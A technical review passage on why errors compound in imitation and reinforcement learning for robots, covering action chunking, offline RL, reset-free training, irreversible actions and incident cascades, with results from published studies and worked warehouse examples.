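The improvement comes from analysing whole runs. The older proof adds up the chances of a mistake at every step, even though many of those mistakes may fall in the same few runs. Foster and colleagues instead bound how much the learner's behaviour over an entire run can differ from the expert's. If the learner departs from the expert in a fraction p of runs and loses at most R in each, its average loss is at most pR, however long the runs are. This is consistent with the two-state chain, where the agent goes astray in 63% of 1,000-step runs and would need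 an ε of about 0.0001 to reduce that to 10%. The result doesn't help an agent that has already strayed, because the proof is based on the worst case, in which it loses that run's entire reward.

The learner must also use the same policy at every step. If it trains a separate policy for each step, the T² dependence remains when R equals T. The dependence also remains in the worst case for experts that choose randomly between actions, although Foster and colleagues prove a better result for these experts under a condition similar to recovery. They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *Beam Rider*, using runs of different lengths. After they rescaled the rewards to remove the effect of length, the gap between learner and expert stayed the same for the robot and shrank slightly in the game.

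### Exponential growth with continuous actions

All of these bounds count how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. Counting works for discrete choices such as left or right, but not for a continuous action such as a steering angle, because the learner will almost never match the expert's angle exactly and so will be counted as wrong at almost every step. The size of each error and the system's response to it matter instead.

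*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems in which one would expect small errors to fade. The systems are exponentially stable, both without control and under the expert's control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance stays below a bound that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The expert is also smooth, so it responds to slightly different states with slightly different actions, and it never acts at random.

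Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in some problems where an agent imitates an expert, any learner that produces a smooth, deterministic policy has an error in operation at least e^{cT} times the best achievable error on the expert's states. Here T is the number of steps and c is a constant above 0. The bound also holds if the policy adds random noise that doesn't depend on the state. It applies to every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings, including offline reinforcement learning.

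The proof rests on two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. Each has an expert that keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A simple case in one dimension gives the idea. Let x be a robot's distance from the centre of its lane and u its steering command. In system B, someone has swapped the wires of the steering motor:

$$\text{A: } x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + u_t \qquad\qquad \text{B: } x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t - u_t$$

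Expert A steers with u = −0.4x and expert B with u = 0.4x. Each reduces the deviation to 0.4 of its size at every step on its own system. If the learner applies expert A's rule to system B, the deviation is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 at every step, so a deviation of 1 millimetre grows to about 1.5 metres in 40 steps. Without any steering, the deviation would fade away.

If both experts stay exactly in the centre of the lane, their recordings contain only zeros, and no one can use them to tell the two systems apart. In this simple case, the learner could stay safe by never steering. The proof rules out that option with a construction that builds on two-dimensional systems. There, a policy that does nothing would keep either system stable but would copy the expert's recorded actions poorly, and a smooth policy that copies them well destabilises one of the two systems.

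Simchowitz and colleagues also tested several methods on a simulated system of this kind. An ordinary network trained to minimise squared error drifted far off course. A diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise in stages to produce an action, did better, and it improved further when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Sending no commands, or random ones, caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both approaches eventually did better than every learned policy.

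These are worst cases that the researchers constructed. The lower bound does not cover policies that have memory, respond abruptly to small changes or vary their randomness with the state. A learner that knows the system's dynamics can avoid the problem in principle. Plain behaviour cloning can also avoid it if the expert keeps the system stable and its recordings are spread widely enough over the states around its usual path. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control, as a balancing robot is, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can rule out exponential growth in errors.

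### Committing to several actions at a time

Executing several actions at a time is standard practice in robotics under the name action chunking. The policy looks at the current state, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out some or all of them before it looks again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this prevents exponential growth if the sequences are long enough and the system is stable without feedback from the policy. They define stability by comparing two runs of the same system, one with states x and actions u and the other with x′ and u′. There must be constants K ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

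$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \;\le\; K\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1 - x'_1\| \;+\; K\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

In other words, the effect of a different starting point or a different action fades by a factor of ρ per step.

The robot with the swapped wires meets this condition, because its deviation shrinks by a fifth per step when it isn't steering. Suppose again that the learner has adopted expert A's rule and drives system B. This time it measures its position only at the start of each sequence, then issues the commands that expert A would have given from that position in system A. The table shows how a deviation of 1 millimetre changes.

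| Actions per measurement | Deviation after one sequence | Deviation after 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 mm | 79 mm |
| 2 | 1.12 mm | 3.9 mm |
| 3 | 0.96 mm | 0.72 mm |
| 4 | 0.79 mm | 0.25 mm |
| 8 | 0.33 mm | 0.04 mm |

The deviation grows when the learner takes one or two actions per measurement and shrinks when it takes three or more. The learner's commands are wrong in every case, but a longer sequence gives the system's own stability time to reduce the deviation before the learner measures and responds to it. If the factor in the equations were 1.1 instead of 0.8, a longer sequence would only give the deviation more time to grow. Zhang and colleagues note that many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller tracks whatever position the policy commands.

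Zhang and colleagues analyse a change to the data for systems that are unstable without control. While the expert works, the experimenters add random noise to some of the actions it executes but record the actions it intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off the expert's usual path, so the recordings show how the expert gets back. This prevents errors from growing exponentially, as long as the expert itself keeps the system stable. Zhang and colleagues show that noise of equal strength in all directions is enough, and that the learner doesn't need to query the expert again. In a simulation of a running two-legged "half-cheetah", sufficiently strong noise improved performance about as much as methods that collect data in several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, noise helped reliably, while the methods with several rounds sometimes did worse. However, someone has to disturb the expert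 on purpose, which is easier in a simulator than in a real warehouse.

One drawback of action chunking is that a robot committed to eight actions can't react to a shelf that comes into view after the first.

### Memory as a rival explanation

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that action chunking helps mostly because it lets robot policies imitate human experts who rely on memory, whereas many researchers have taken its practical success as a sign of how much compounding error matters. A person teaching a robot by remote control may pause for a second before inserting a part, and remembers how long the pause has lasted. Most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, so in the middle of a pause they can't tell whether to wait or go on, and may wait until time runs out. A policy that executes the whole pause as one sequence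 doesn't have to make that decision midway.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg into a table top, pushing a T-shaped block to a target, fitting a gear among others, and completing four chores in a kitchen. They trained diffusion policies to predict 15 actions from two frames, and had the robot execute between 1 and 15 of those actions before observing again. For each setting, they ran 500 test episodes with each of five saved versions of the policy and reported the best result.

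The main comparison was between demonstrations from humans and demonstrations from experts without memory, mostly scripts that chose each action from what the policy could also see. With human demonstrations, success on every task was highest when the robot took an intermediate number of actions before looking again. With memoryless experts, success was highest when the robot looked again after every action or nearly every action, and it fell as the sequences grew longer. When the researchers added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the script for the table task, the advantage of longer sequences returned.

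Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding error directly, though only on the table task. If compounding error were the main reason to execute long sequences, reducing it should have moved the best sequence length towards a single action. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless script, the best length was four actions, so compounding error does seem to matter when data are scarce. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 made little difference to the best length. The researchers then ran three rounds in which the scripted expert took over where the policy had begun to fail, adding 40 of these corrections to the data each time. This shifted the results slightly towards shorter sequences for the memoryless expert, but not noticeably for the expert with memory. Adding noise to the demonstrations, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, raised success at some settings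 but did not clearly favour shorter sequences. Zeng and colleagues do not consider the noise experiment a clean test, because the noise interacts with the expert's memory.

Giving the policy more frames largely solved the problem, as expected if missing memory was the cause. On the table task with 200 human demonstrations, the best number of actions to execute fell from six with two frames to one or two with 16 or 20 frames. With 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert with memory, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. The table gives success rates for two real robot arms that the researchers trained to tip a single pill out of a bottle and to slide a paper slip into a small plastic bag.

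| Task | Frames the policy sees | 2 actions at a time | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Slip | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

Each figure is based on only 20 trials. The 95% confidence intervals are 70% to 97% for the 90% result and 53% to 89% for the 75% result with two frames, so the difference between them is uncertain. The overall pattern matches the simulations.

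In many of the failures that Zeng and colleagues describe, the robot keeps returning to familiar states instead of leaving them. For example, it lines up the table leg again and again, and each movement resembles one in the demonstrations. These failures are not compounding error in the sense of the quadratic bound, and an alarm that checks each state separately for unfamiliarity could easily miss them.

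The study addresses only why long action sequences help, not whether errors compound at all. The policies trained on memoryless experts did best when they could correct themselves at every step, even though nothing in these tasks moves unexpectedly. With longer sequences, the robot more often missed the socket or let the table top slide away. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that long sequences helped on a task of hanging up a tool, even with a memoryless expert whose inputs the learner could fully observe. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the training set was too small, or that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time and discarding its failed attempts could have made the remaining demonstrations look as if they depended on memory. They did not test either explanation.

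In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) reached a partly different answer in the same month. They used Libero-90, a benchmark of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The human's action at a given moment was easiest to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier, which suggests that people act on what they saw slightly earlier. A policy that chose one action at a time from an image with this delay did as well as action chunking or better, so committing to a whole sequence of actions was not necessary.

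Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to this match with human delay and part to reduced compounding error, since a policy that acts on older images also compounds its errors less. They also propose a third mechanism, in which a policy trained on sequences learns to predict the same action from many earlier images and so behaves like a group of policies whose errors partly cancel. When they ran such a policy one action at a time and picked the delay at random, it matched action chunking in all their simulated and real tasks. They give compounding error a larger role than Zeng and colleagues do. The amount of data may be one reason, because Libero has only 50 demonstrations per task, while Zeng and colleagues still found a clear effect with 100.

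## Why reinforcement learning does not remove the problem

The T²ε bound applies to a policy that never acts during training. A reinforcement learning agent usually does act, which suggests an optimistic argument:

1. The agent trains on the states that its own policy reaches.
2. Some of its actions are errors, so it also practises in the states to which its errors lead.
3. After deployment, its own actions can therefore no longer take it anywhere unfamiliar.

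The argument is right that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviour cloning, reduces errors on the learner's own states. But it weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, so the agent gets hardly any practice in states it rarely visits. The argument also assumes that the deployed environment matches the training environment and that the agent collects its own data.

### Robots that practise on their own mistakes

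The best evidence for the optimistic argument comes from real robots. In its announcement of the robot model *π\*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence blames compounding errors for the unreliability of robots trained only by imitation. The company's remedy is to train the robot on its own mistakes.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with the model, describes the method, called Recap. The model receives camera images and a written instruction and moves two robot arms. The robot attempts a task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action counts as good if it brings the robot sufficiently closer to success than the value function predicted, and human corrections always count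 as good. The model then trains on all the recorded actions, each labelled good or bad, and at deployment the engineers ask it for good ones.

Practice on the robots more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In one run the robot made espresso for 13 hours. Amin and colleagues also tried to remove a single mistake. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

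Others have since extended the approach. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trained one policy on the shared experience of 16 two-armed robots, including human interventions. The policy reached an average success rate of 95% on eight real tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used fleets of up to 96 robots and no additional expert actions. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models trained on videos of people to propose corrections for a robot's failures. Success on seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81% without human intervention.

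Practice removes many of the errors that would otherwise compound, but a single mistake can take a lot of practice to correct. In the T-shirt test, all 1,200 attempts started with the shirt in the difficult position. A warehouse robot that hits a shelf once a year doesn't get that much practice with its mistake.

### A good policy rarely practises recovery

As a policy improves, it makes fewer errors, so its new training data contain fewer of the states that follow errors. In a million training steps, an early policy with an error rate of 0.01 makes about 10,000 errors, while a later one with an error rate of 0.00001 makes about 10. If there are 100 different ways to go wrong, those 10 errors include at most 10 of them, and at least 90 are missing from the latest million steps. The network keeps training on the states it sees and can forget what it learned about the others.

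A training run may also end just when recovery would begin. In many simulated walking tasks, the simulator ends the run when the robot falls, so the agent never practises getting up. If a warehouse simulator ended each run at the first collision, the robot would never have to drive among fallen goods.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how often trained agents fail away from their usual path. They trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, ten for each combination of robot and learning algorithm. Partway through a successful run by one agent, the "stranger", another agent took over, and the run counted as a failure if the robot then fell. The environment stayed the same throughout. The table gives failure rates for three common algorithms. The first figure in each cell is for agents that continued from their own states, and the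 second is for agents that took over from a stranger trained with the same algorithm.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% → 38.0% | 0.6% → 60.5% | 3.9% → 81.6% |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.3% → 36.9% | 0.0% → 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.5% → 19.8% | 0.9% → 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 3.5% |

The strangers almost never fell from these states, so it was possible to stay upright from them. Lan and colleagues plotted the states of six humanoid agents and found that they barely overlapped, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in its own fixed posture. An agent that took over had to shift from the stranger's posture to its own, and often fell while doing so. The four-legged ant is hard to tip over, which probably explains its low failure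 rates.

On their own paths, most of these agents failed in about 1% of cases or fewer, as the optimistic argument would predict. The test shows that little of that skill carries over to other states, although individual agents varied widely. The figures do not measure how often an agent reaches such states through its own actions.

Lan and colleagues then changed the training by starting some runs from states the agent had visited before, favoring those where its current estimate of future reward was low. With the same three million training steps, the failure rate of SAC humanoids on other SAC agents' states fell from 38.0% to 5.8%. On the states of the strangers with which they had failed most often, it fell from 83.8% to 25.2%. Ordinary performance did not suffer. Since the agents had already visited all of these restart states, passing through them once had evidently not been enough.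 The method needs a simulator that can restore any earlier state, which is impossible in a real warehouse.

*Bad Habits* (2023) shows that agents which keep to certain trajectories learn correlations that hold only on those trajectories, and so form habits that fail when they leave them. For example, suppose a robot always approaches a pillar from the north and turns left there to reach the loading bay. Because its own route makes left the correct turn every time, it may learn "turn left at the pillar", which sends it the wrong way when a detour brings it there from the south. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls the ability these agents lack "out-of-trajectory generalization", because the environment is the same and only the path through it differs. It cites Lan and colleagues' results among the evidence for such habits.

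### A small difference opens new paths

The state visitation distribution depends on the environment as well as the policy. Suppose that, at each step, a deployed environment has a probability δ of sending the agent to a state it never visited in training. As in the two-state chain with no way back, the probability of this happening at least once in T steps is 1 − (1 − δ)^T, which is 39% for δ = 0.001 and T = 500. From then on, the agent may be acting in states it never trained in, even if it made no errors in the training environment.

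Witty, Lee and colleagues tested small differences of this kind in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using *Amidar*, an Atari game similar to *Pac-Man*. The player earns reward the first time it travels along each line segment of a grid, and must avoid five enemies. They built a copy of the game in which they could change individual features, and trained agents with a version of DQN, which estimates the value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

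In one case, the researchers filled in a single line segment before the game began. This left the agent slightly closer to completing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. When they filled in up to four segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and many games ended before it completed even one segment.

Witty and colleagues also trained separate agents on the changed games to test whether those games were simply harder. An agent trained with filled segments earned 77% of the normal reward, and one trained with random starting positions earned 90%. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for most of the collapse in these two cases. There is less support for this explanation in games with some enemies removed, where even an agent trained on them earned only 14%.

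The researchers also started agents from states that human players or other agents had reached, or made them take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of a game. The network overestimated the value of states in all these tests. On the agent's usual path, the network's errors were small and about as often too low as too high. Longer training raised the score in the normal game but slightly reduced performance in the changed ones. Starting each training game with 50 random actions helped most and almost doubled the reward in games with changed features.

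Witty and colleagues' agents learned a single game from scratch. π\*0.6 was trained on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations before it practised any particular task, and it folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. This was a demonstration rather than a controlled test, but it suggests that broad training makes small differences much less harmful than they were for the game-playing agents. Broad training works by making more states familiar, so it helps least with accidents that are rare in every dataset.

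### Learning from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and never acts during training, so it cannot learn from anomalies that its own actions would create. Behaviour cloning has the same limitation, but offline reinforcement learning adds a further danger because it looks for actions better than the recorded ones, which can lead the agent into situations the data does not cover.

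Many such methods learn a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with γ as the discount factor. For each recorded transition from s to s′ with reward r, the learner moves its estimate towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum covers every possible action in s′, including actions nobody tried there. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting unrealistic values extrapolation error. The invented numbers below are for a robot in front of a misplaced shelf.

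| Action | Times in the data | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive around the shelf | 900 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Wait | 90 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Reverse | 10 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Drive over the shelf | 0 | −20.0 | 9.5 |

The error develops as follows.

1. The data contain no example of driving over a shelf. The network fills the gap from cases that look similar to it, such as driving ahead on a clear floor, and arrives at 9.5.
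2. The learner chooses the action with the highest estimate, so its policy is now to drive over the shelf.
3. The estimate spreads to earlier states. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the action that brought the robot to the shelf gets a target of 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55, when the correct figure is 0.9 × 8.0 = 7.2. The learner now overrates an action that the data cover well.
4. Nothing corrects the mistake. An agent that learned by acting would drive over the shelf, receive its −20 and lower the estimate, at the price of one accident. A fixed dataset never supplies that experience.

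This can happen even if the network's estimates are not too high on average. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 8 on average, because taking the maximum tends to select an overestimate. This learner therefore steers towards unfamiliar states, whereas a cloned policy enters them by accident.

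Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on the simulated one-legged hopper, using the DDPG algorithm. They trained one agent normally, by letting it act, and gave its data to a second agent that never acted. The second agent did much worse in every trial, although both learned from the same data with the same algorithm. It also did badly with a large and varied dataset, and with a million transitions from an expert. In the expert case, it soon began to prefer actions the expert had never taken, and its value estimates grew without limit.

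Their remedy restricts the learner to actions that resemble those in the data. They prove that, in a finite environment without randomness, such a learner does at least as well as the policy that collected the data if it starts from a state in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the existing algorithms it tested on Atari games did worse than the policy that collected the data. A version of the restricted method did better than all of those algorithms.

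Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined the cause more closely using a method called tandem learning. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movements learned to see properly. In tandem learning, an active agent plays an Atari game and learns from the results. A passive agent with the same kind of network trains on the same data in the same order, but never chooses the actions. The two networks differ only in their random starting values.

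The passive agents generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 games. In a harsher version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained active agent, which then stopped learning but continued to supply data. When the copy trained on this data, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

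Ostrovski and colleagues then looked for the cause of the failure. Replacing the passive agent's targets with the active agent's narrowed the gap only slightly. The collapse also occurred when they trained the passive network to predict the rewards that had followed each recorded action, without taking a maximum over actions. They concluded that the main cause is a flexible network's poor estimates for actions its data rarely include, and that the spread of errors through the targets amplifies the problem. Small errors compound once the network is used to choose actions.

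The same study gives strong evidence that practice helps. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did. Recap benefits because every round adds new attempts by the current policy. It trains on stored data between rounds, but its value function predicts the outcomes of recorded attempts and never takes a maximum over untried actions.

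### Training without resets

Most reinforcement learning experiments return the agent to a starting state every few hundred or thousand steps. In a simulator this takes no effort, but with a real robot, somebody has to put a mug back or restack a shelf. Without that help, the agent has to keep training in whatever mess it has made.

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark of six simulated tasks to study this situation. They reset the environment only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table gives each trained policy's score, from 0 to 1, on three of the tasks when it started from the normal starting states. FBRL, R3L and VaPRL are designed for training with few resets. FBRL, for instance, trains a second policy to undo the task.

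| Method | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, few resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FBRL, few resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L, few resets | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL, few resets | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Standard method, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The peg task was easy to learn with frequent resets and practically impossible without them. Sharma and colleagues found that agents with frequent resets stayed near the starting and goal positions. Without frequent resets, the gripper in the mug task drifted into the corners of the table, the peg got stuck around the box it was meant to enter, and a four-legged robot wandered away from its targets. The agents were training on states their own policies had reached, which is the premise of the optimistic argument, but much of that experience was of little use for the task.

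Sharma and colleagues also found an advantage in training without frequent resets. When they started the trained policies for the mug task from positions all over the table, the performance of the policy trained with frequent resets fell by 37.4%, compared with 14.3% for FBRL and 2% for VaPRL. Agents that had to get out of awkward positions during training were better prepared for them. This is the strongest support for the optimistic argument, although the comparison covers only one task and only methods that had learned it.

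This kind of practice requires that the agent can get back to a state from which it can try again. Sharma and colleagues point out that a robot arm can push an object out of its reach, and then no sequence of actions will retrieve it. The newer robot systems still have this limit to some extent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' method generates corrections from failures that the robot can still repair. Amin and colleagues relied on people to reset the scene between attempts, and suggest that a high-level policy could eventually plan the resets itself.

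## How an unfamiliar state turns into lasting harm

A robot arm that pushes a mug out of its reach can't retrieve it, but nobody gets hurt. A robot that drives onto a green floor for the first time can keep going. The fallen goods in the shelf example are worse because they are unfamiliar to the robot, dangerous to it and hard to get away from.

### Hazards and anomalies

A hazard is a state from which harm to people, property or the agent is likely. The green floor is an anomaly but not a hazard. A crossing where robots and workers share the floor may be hazardous even though the robot passed it thousands of times in training, and an alarm for unfamiliar states would not go off there.

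Danger also depends on whose harm counts. Müller and colleagues imagine a car whose only goal is to drive between two places on a highway. It might ignore signs of a forest fire beside the road, which are irrelevant to its task but matter a great deal to people nearby.

Safety engineers often specify an operational design domain, the range of conditions under which they must show that a system is safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish this domain from what a network has learned. If a car is built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside its domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training pictures for the car to learn it. Even when the training pictures include a sign, the network may fail to learn it because the engineers chose the training settings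 that gave the best overall score, and the car can then misread the sign.

### Which transitions an agent can undo

A transition from state s to state s′ is reversible if some policy gets from s′ back to s with high probability within a set number of steps. Otherwise it is irreversible. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, turn this into a number for each action. The degree of reversibility of action a in state s, within K steps, is the highest probability of return that any policy can achieve:

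$$\phi_K(s,a) = \sup_{\pi} P\big(\text{return to } s \text{ within } K \text{ steps after taking } a \mid \pi\big)$$

They use "reversible" only for a probability of 1 with no time limit, and "irreversible" only for a probability of 0. An engineer might instead count a 99% probability within a minute as reversible.

Whether an action counts as irreversible can depend on K, the number of moves allowed for undoing it. In the puzzle game *Sokoban*, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes but can't pull them. Grinsztajn and colleagues show an example where pushing a box against a wall takes at least 17 moves to undo, so the push is irreversible for K = 10 but reversible for K = 20.

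The definition requires some policy, not necessarily the agent's own. For example, Lan and colleagues' humanoid agents often fell from states in which other agents had kept their balance.

Engineers must also decide what counts as the same state. If the state includes the battery charge and the time of day, no robot ever returns to it. If it includes only the robot's coordinates, a robot can "undo" a collision by backing away from an injured worker. Even exact restoration can do damage. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) shows that restoring a file's old contents after an AI agent's edit can erase a colleague's later work.

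Many irreversible actions, such as handing a parcel to a customer, are harmless or useful. Irreversibility matters most when the agent enters a hazardous state, because a mistake there can leave it in danger until someone intervenes.

### Blocked aisles and bent wheels

Fallen goods can keep the robot in unfamiliar states longer by blocking its way out. In the two-state chain, where the agent errs with probability ε and returns to familiar states with probability r per step, an obstruction lowers r. If the goods block the only aisle, r falls to 0 until somebody clears them.

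Damage such as a bent wheel stays with the robot after it leaves the aisle, so the damage can raise ε in familiar places as well as lower r in unfamiliar ones. Sensors can also be damaged. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and worn sensor mountings that vibrate among the faults that shift a system's inputs away from its training data.

Over a long run, the agent spends a fraction ε/(ε + r) of its steps in the unfamiliar state. The table applies this formula to invented values.

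| Condition | Error rate ε | Chance of return r | Share of steps in the unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound robot, clear aisles | 0.001 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Sound robot, most ways out blocked | 0.001 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Damaged robot, clear aisles | 0.01 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Damaged robot, most ways out blocked | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |

In the last row, the obstruction divides r by five and the damage then halves it. Their combined effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects. The chain keeps ε and r fixed, but a real robot may damage itself further with each collision.

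### When one incident causes the next

Debris also makes the next collision more likely, for the same robot or another. In a real example of this mechanism, Stinson's warehouse robots drove through spills and spread them around the floor.

A simple model treats the result as a cascade. Suppose each incident directly causes m further incidents on average. The first incident then causes m others, these cause m² more between them, and so on. The expected total, including the first incident, is

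$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m} \qquad \text{for } 0 \le m < 1$$

The sum is 2 for m = 0.5 and 10 for m = 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit.

To estimate m, one can multiply the number of robots that pass the debris before someone removes it by each robot's chance of hitting it. If 18 robots pass and each has a 5% chance, m is 0.9. If staff close the aisle after eight robots, m is 0.4 and the expected total drops from 10 to about 1.7. Small changes in m have the largest effect when m is close to 1. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the total only from 2 to about 1.7.

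The model makes several assumptions:

- The average m stays the same throughout the cascade. In reality it may rise as debris piles up, or fall as damaged robots stop moving.
- Each later incident has a single earlier incident as its cause, so nobody counts it twice.
- The cascade never runs out of robots or shelves, and nobody intervenes to stop it as a whole.

The last assumption eventually fails in a real warehouse, so if m is above 1, the cascade can grow until robots run out or people step in.

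Cascades with the same m can also differ greatly in length. If the number of incidents that each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events, 41% of cascades with m = 0.9 end with the first incident. A few very long ones raise the average to 10 incidents. Even when m is above 1, many cascades can die out. For example, if each incident independently causes two others with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, m is 1.2 and two thirds of cascades die out. A warehouse could therefore have several minor spills without trouble and still be at risk of a runaway cascade.

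### Learning which actions cannot be undone

An agent that could recognise irreversible actions in advance could take more care with them. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019), an early attempt at this, proposed training a network to give each state a number that tends to rise as time passes. A sharp rise would then suggest a change that is hard to reverse, such as a broken vase. Grinsztajn and colleagues object that the network learned from an agent acting at random, which may never reach the interesting parts of a task.

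Their own method also uses the order of events. They train a network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. Goods are always on the shelf before they are on the floor, so the network predicts that order with confidence. If a robot often moves back and forth between two cells, the network can predict their order no better than chance. An action's score is the estimated probability that the state before the action appears later in a run than the state after it. The score is near 0 if the order never varies and near 0.5 if both orders are equally common. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the exact score is at least half the probability that the agent's current policy will return to the earlier state. An exact score of 0.05 therefore means the policy returns at most 10% of the time.

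An action can get a low score even if some policy could reverse it. In the three-cell aisle, the advancing robot always visits cell 1 before cell 3 and never goes back, so the method would score its journey as irreversible, although the robot could turn round at any time. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assume that the agent keeps learning and varies its actions. They also prove a minimum score for actions that some policy can reverse, but this minimum shrinks quickly as the way back gets longer. For an agent with four possible moves that picks one at random a tenth of the time, the guaranteed minimum for the 17-move detour is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. Their estimates in *Sokoban* were nevertheless accurate.

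They used the scores in two ways. One version reduces the reward for actions that seem hard to reverse. With this penalty, an agent learned to solve all 1,000 *Sokoban* levels in the test set. The other version blocks any action whose score falls below a threshold. In a small grid world where walking on grass ruins it, an agent with this block reached its goal without spoiling any grass during training, although it learned more slowly. The block relied on an estimator already trained on a random policy's runs. A warehouse operator would also need recordings of falling goods, or a simulator that produces them. A low threshold lets irreversible actions through, while a high one can keep the agent from learning its task.

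Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, had a person supply labels instead. They call a state irreversible if the agent can't return from it to the part of the environment where it started. Once a run enters such a state, every later state is irreversible too, so the person only has to find the first one. The person labels the middle state of the run, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on, which takes about 10 labels for 1,000 steps. The agent uses a network trained on these labels to avoid irreversible states and to request a reset when it seems to be in one.

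In a simulated maze with trenches, about 3,260 labels were enough to cover 200,000 visited states. In versions of Sharma and colleagues' tasks where the agent could lose the object, it needed 80 resets for the mug task and 124 for the peg task, roughly one every 25,000 steps. An agent that used Grinsztajn and colleagues' estimator to decide when to ask for help needed significantly more. Xie and colleagues warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the network may fail to recognise them and request help much too late. They tested the method only in simulation.

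Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, replaced the network with a running estimate of how often the agent returns to a state within K steps of each action. They combined a penalty for low estimates with a rollback, which puts the agent back in its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a grid game with a cliff, falls dropped from 2.2 per episode to 0.004. But rollback alone reduced falls just as much, while the penalty alone led to slightly more falls than ordinary learning, at 2.4 per episode. The result is therefore evidence for rollback, which is possible in a simulator but not in a warehouse, rather than for the reversibility estimate.

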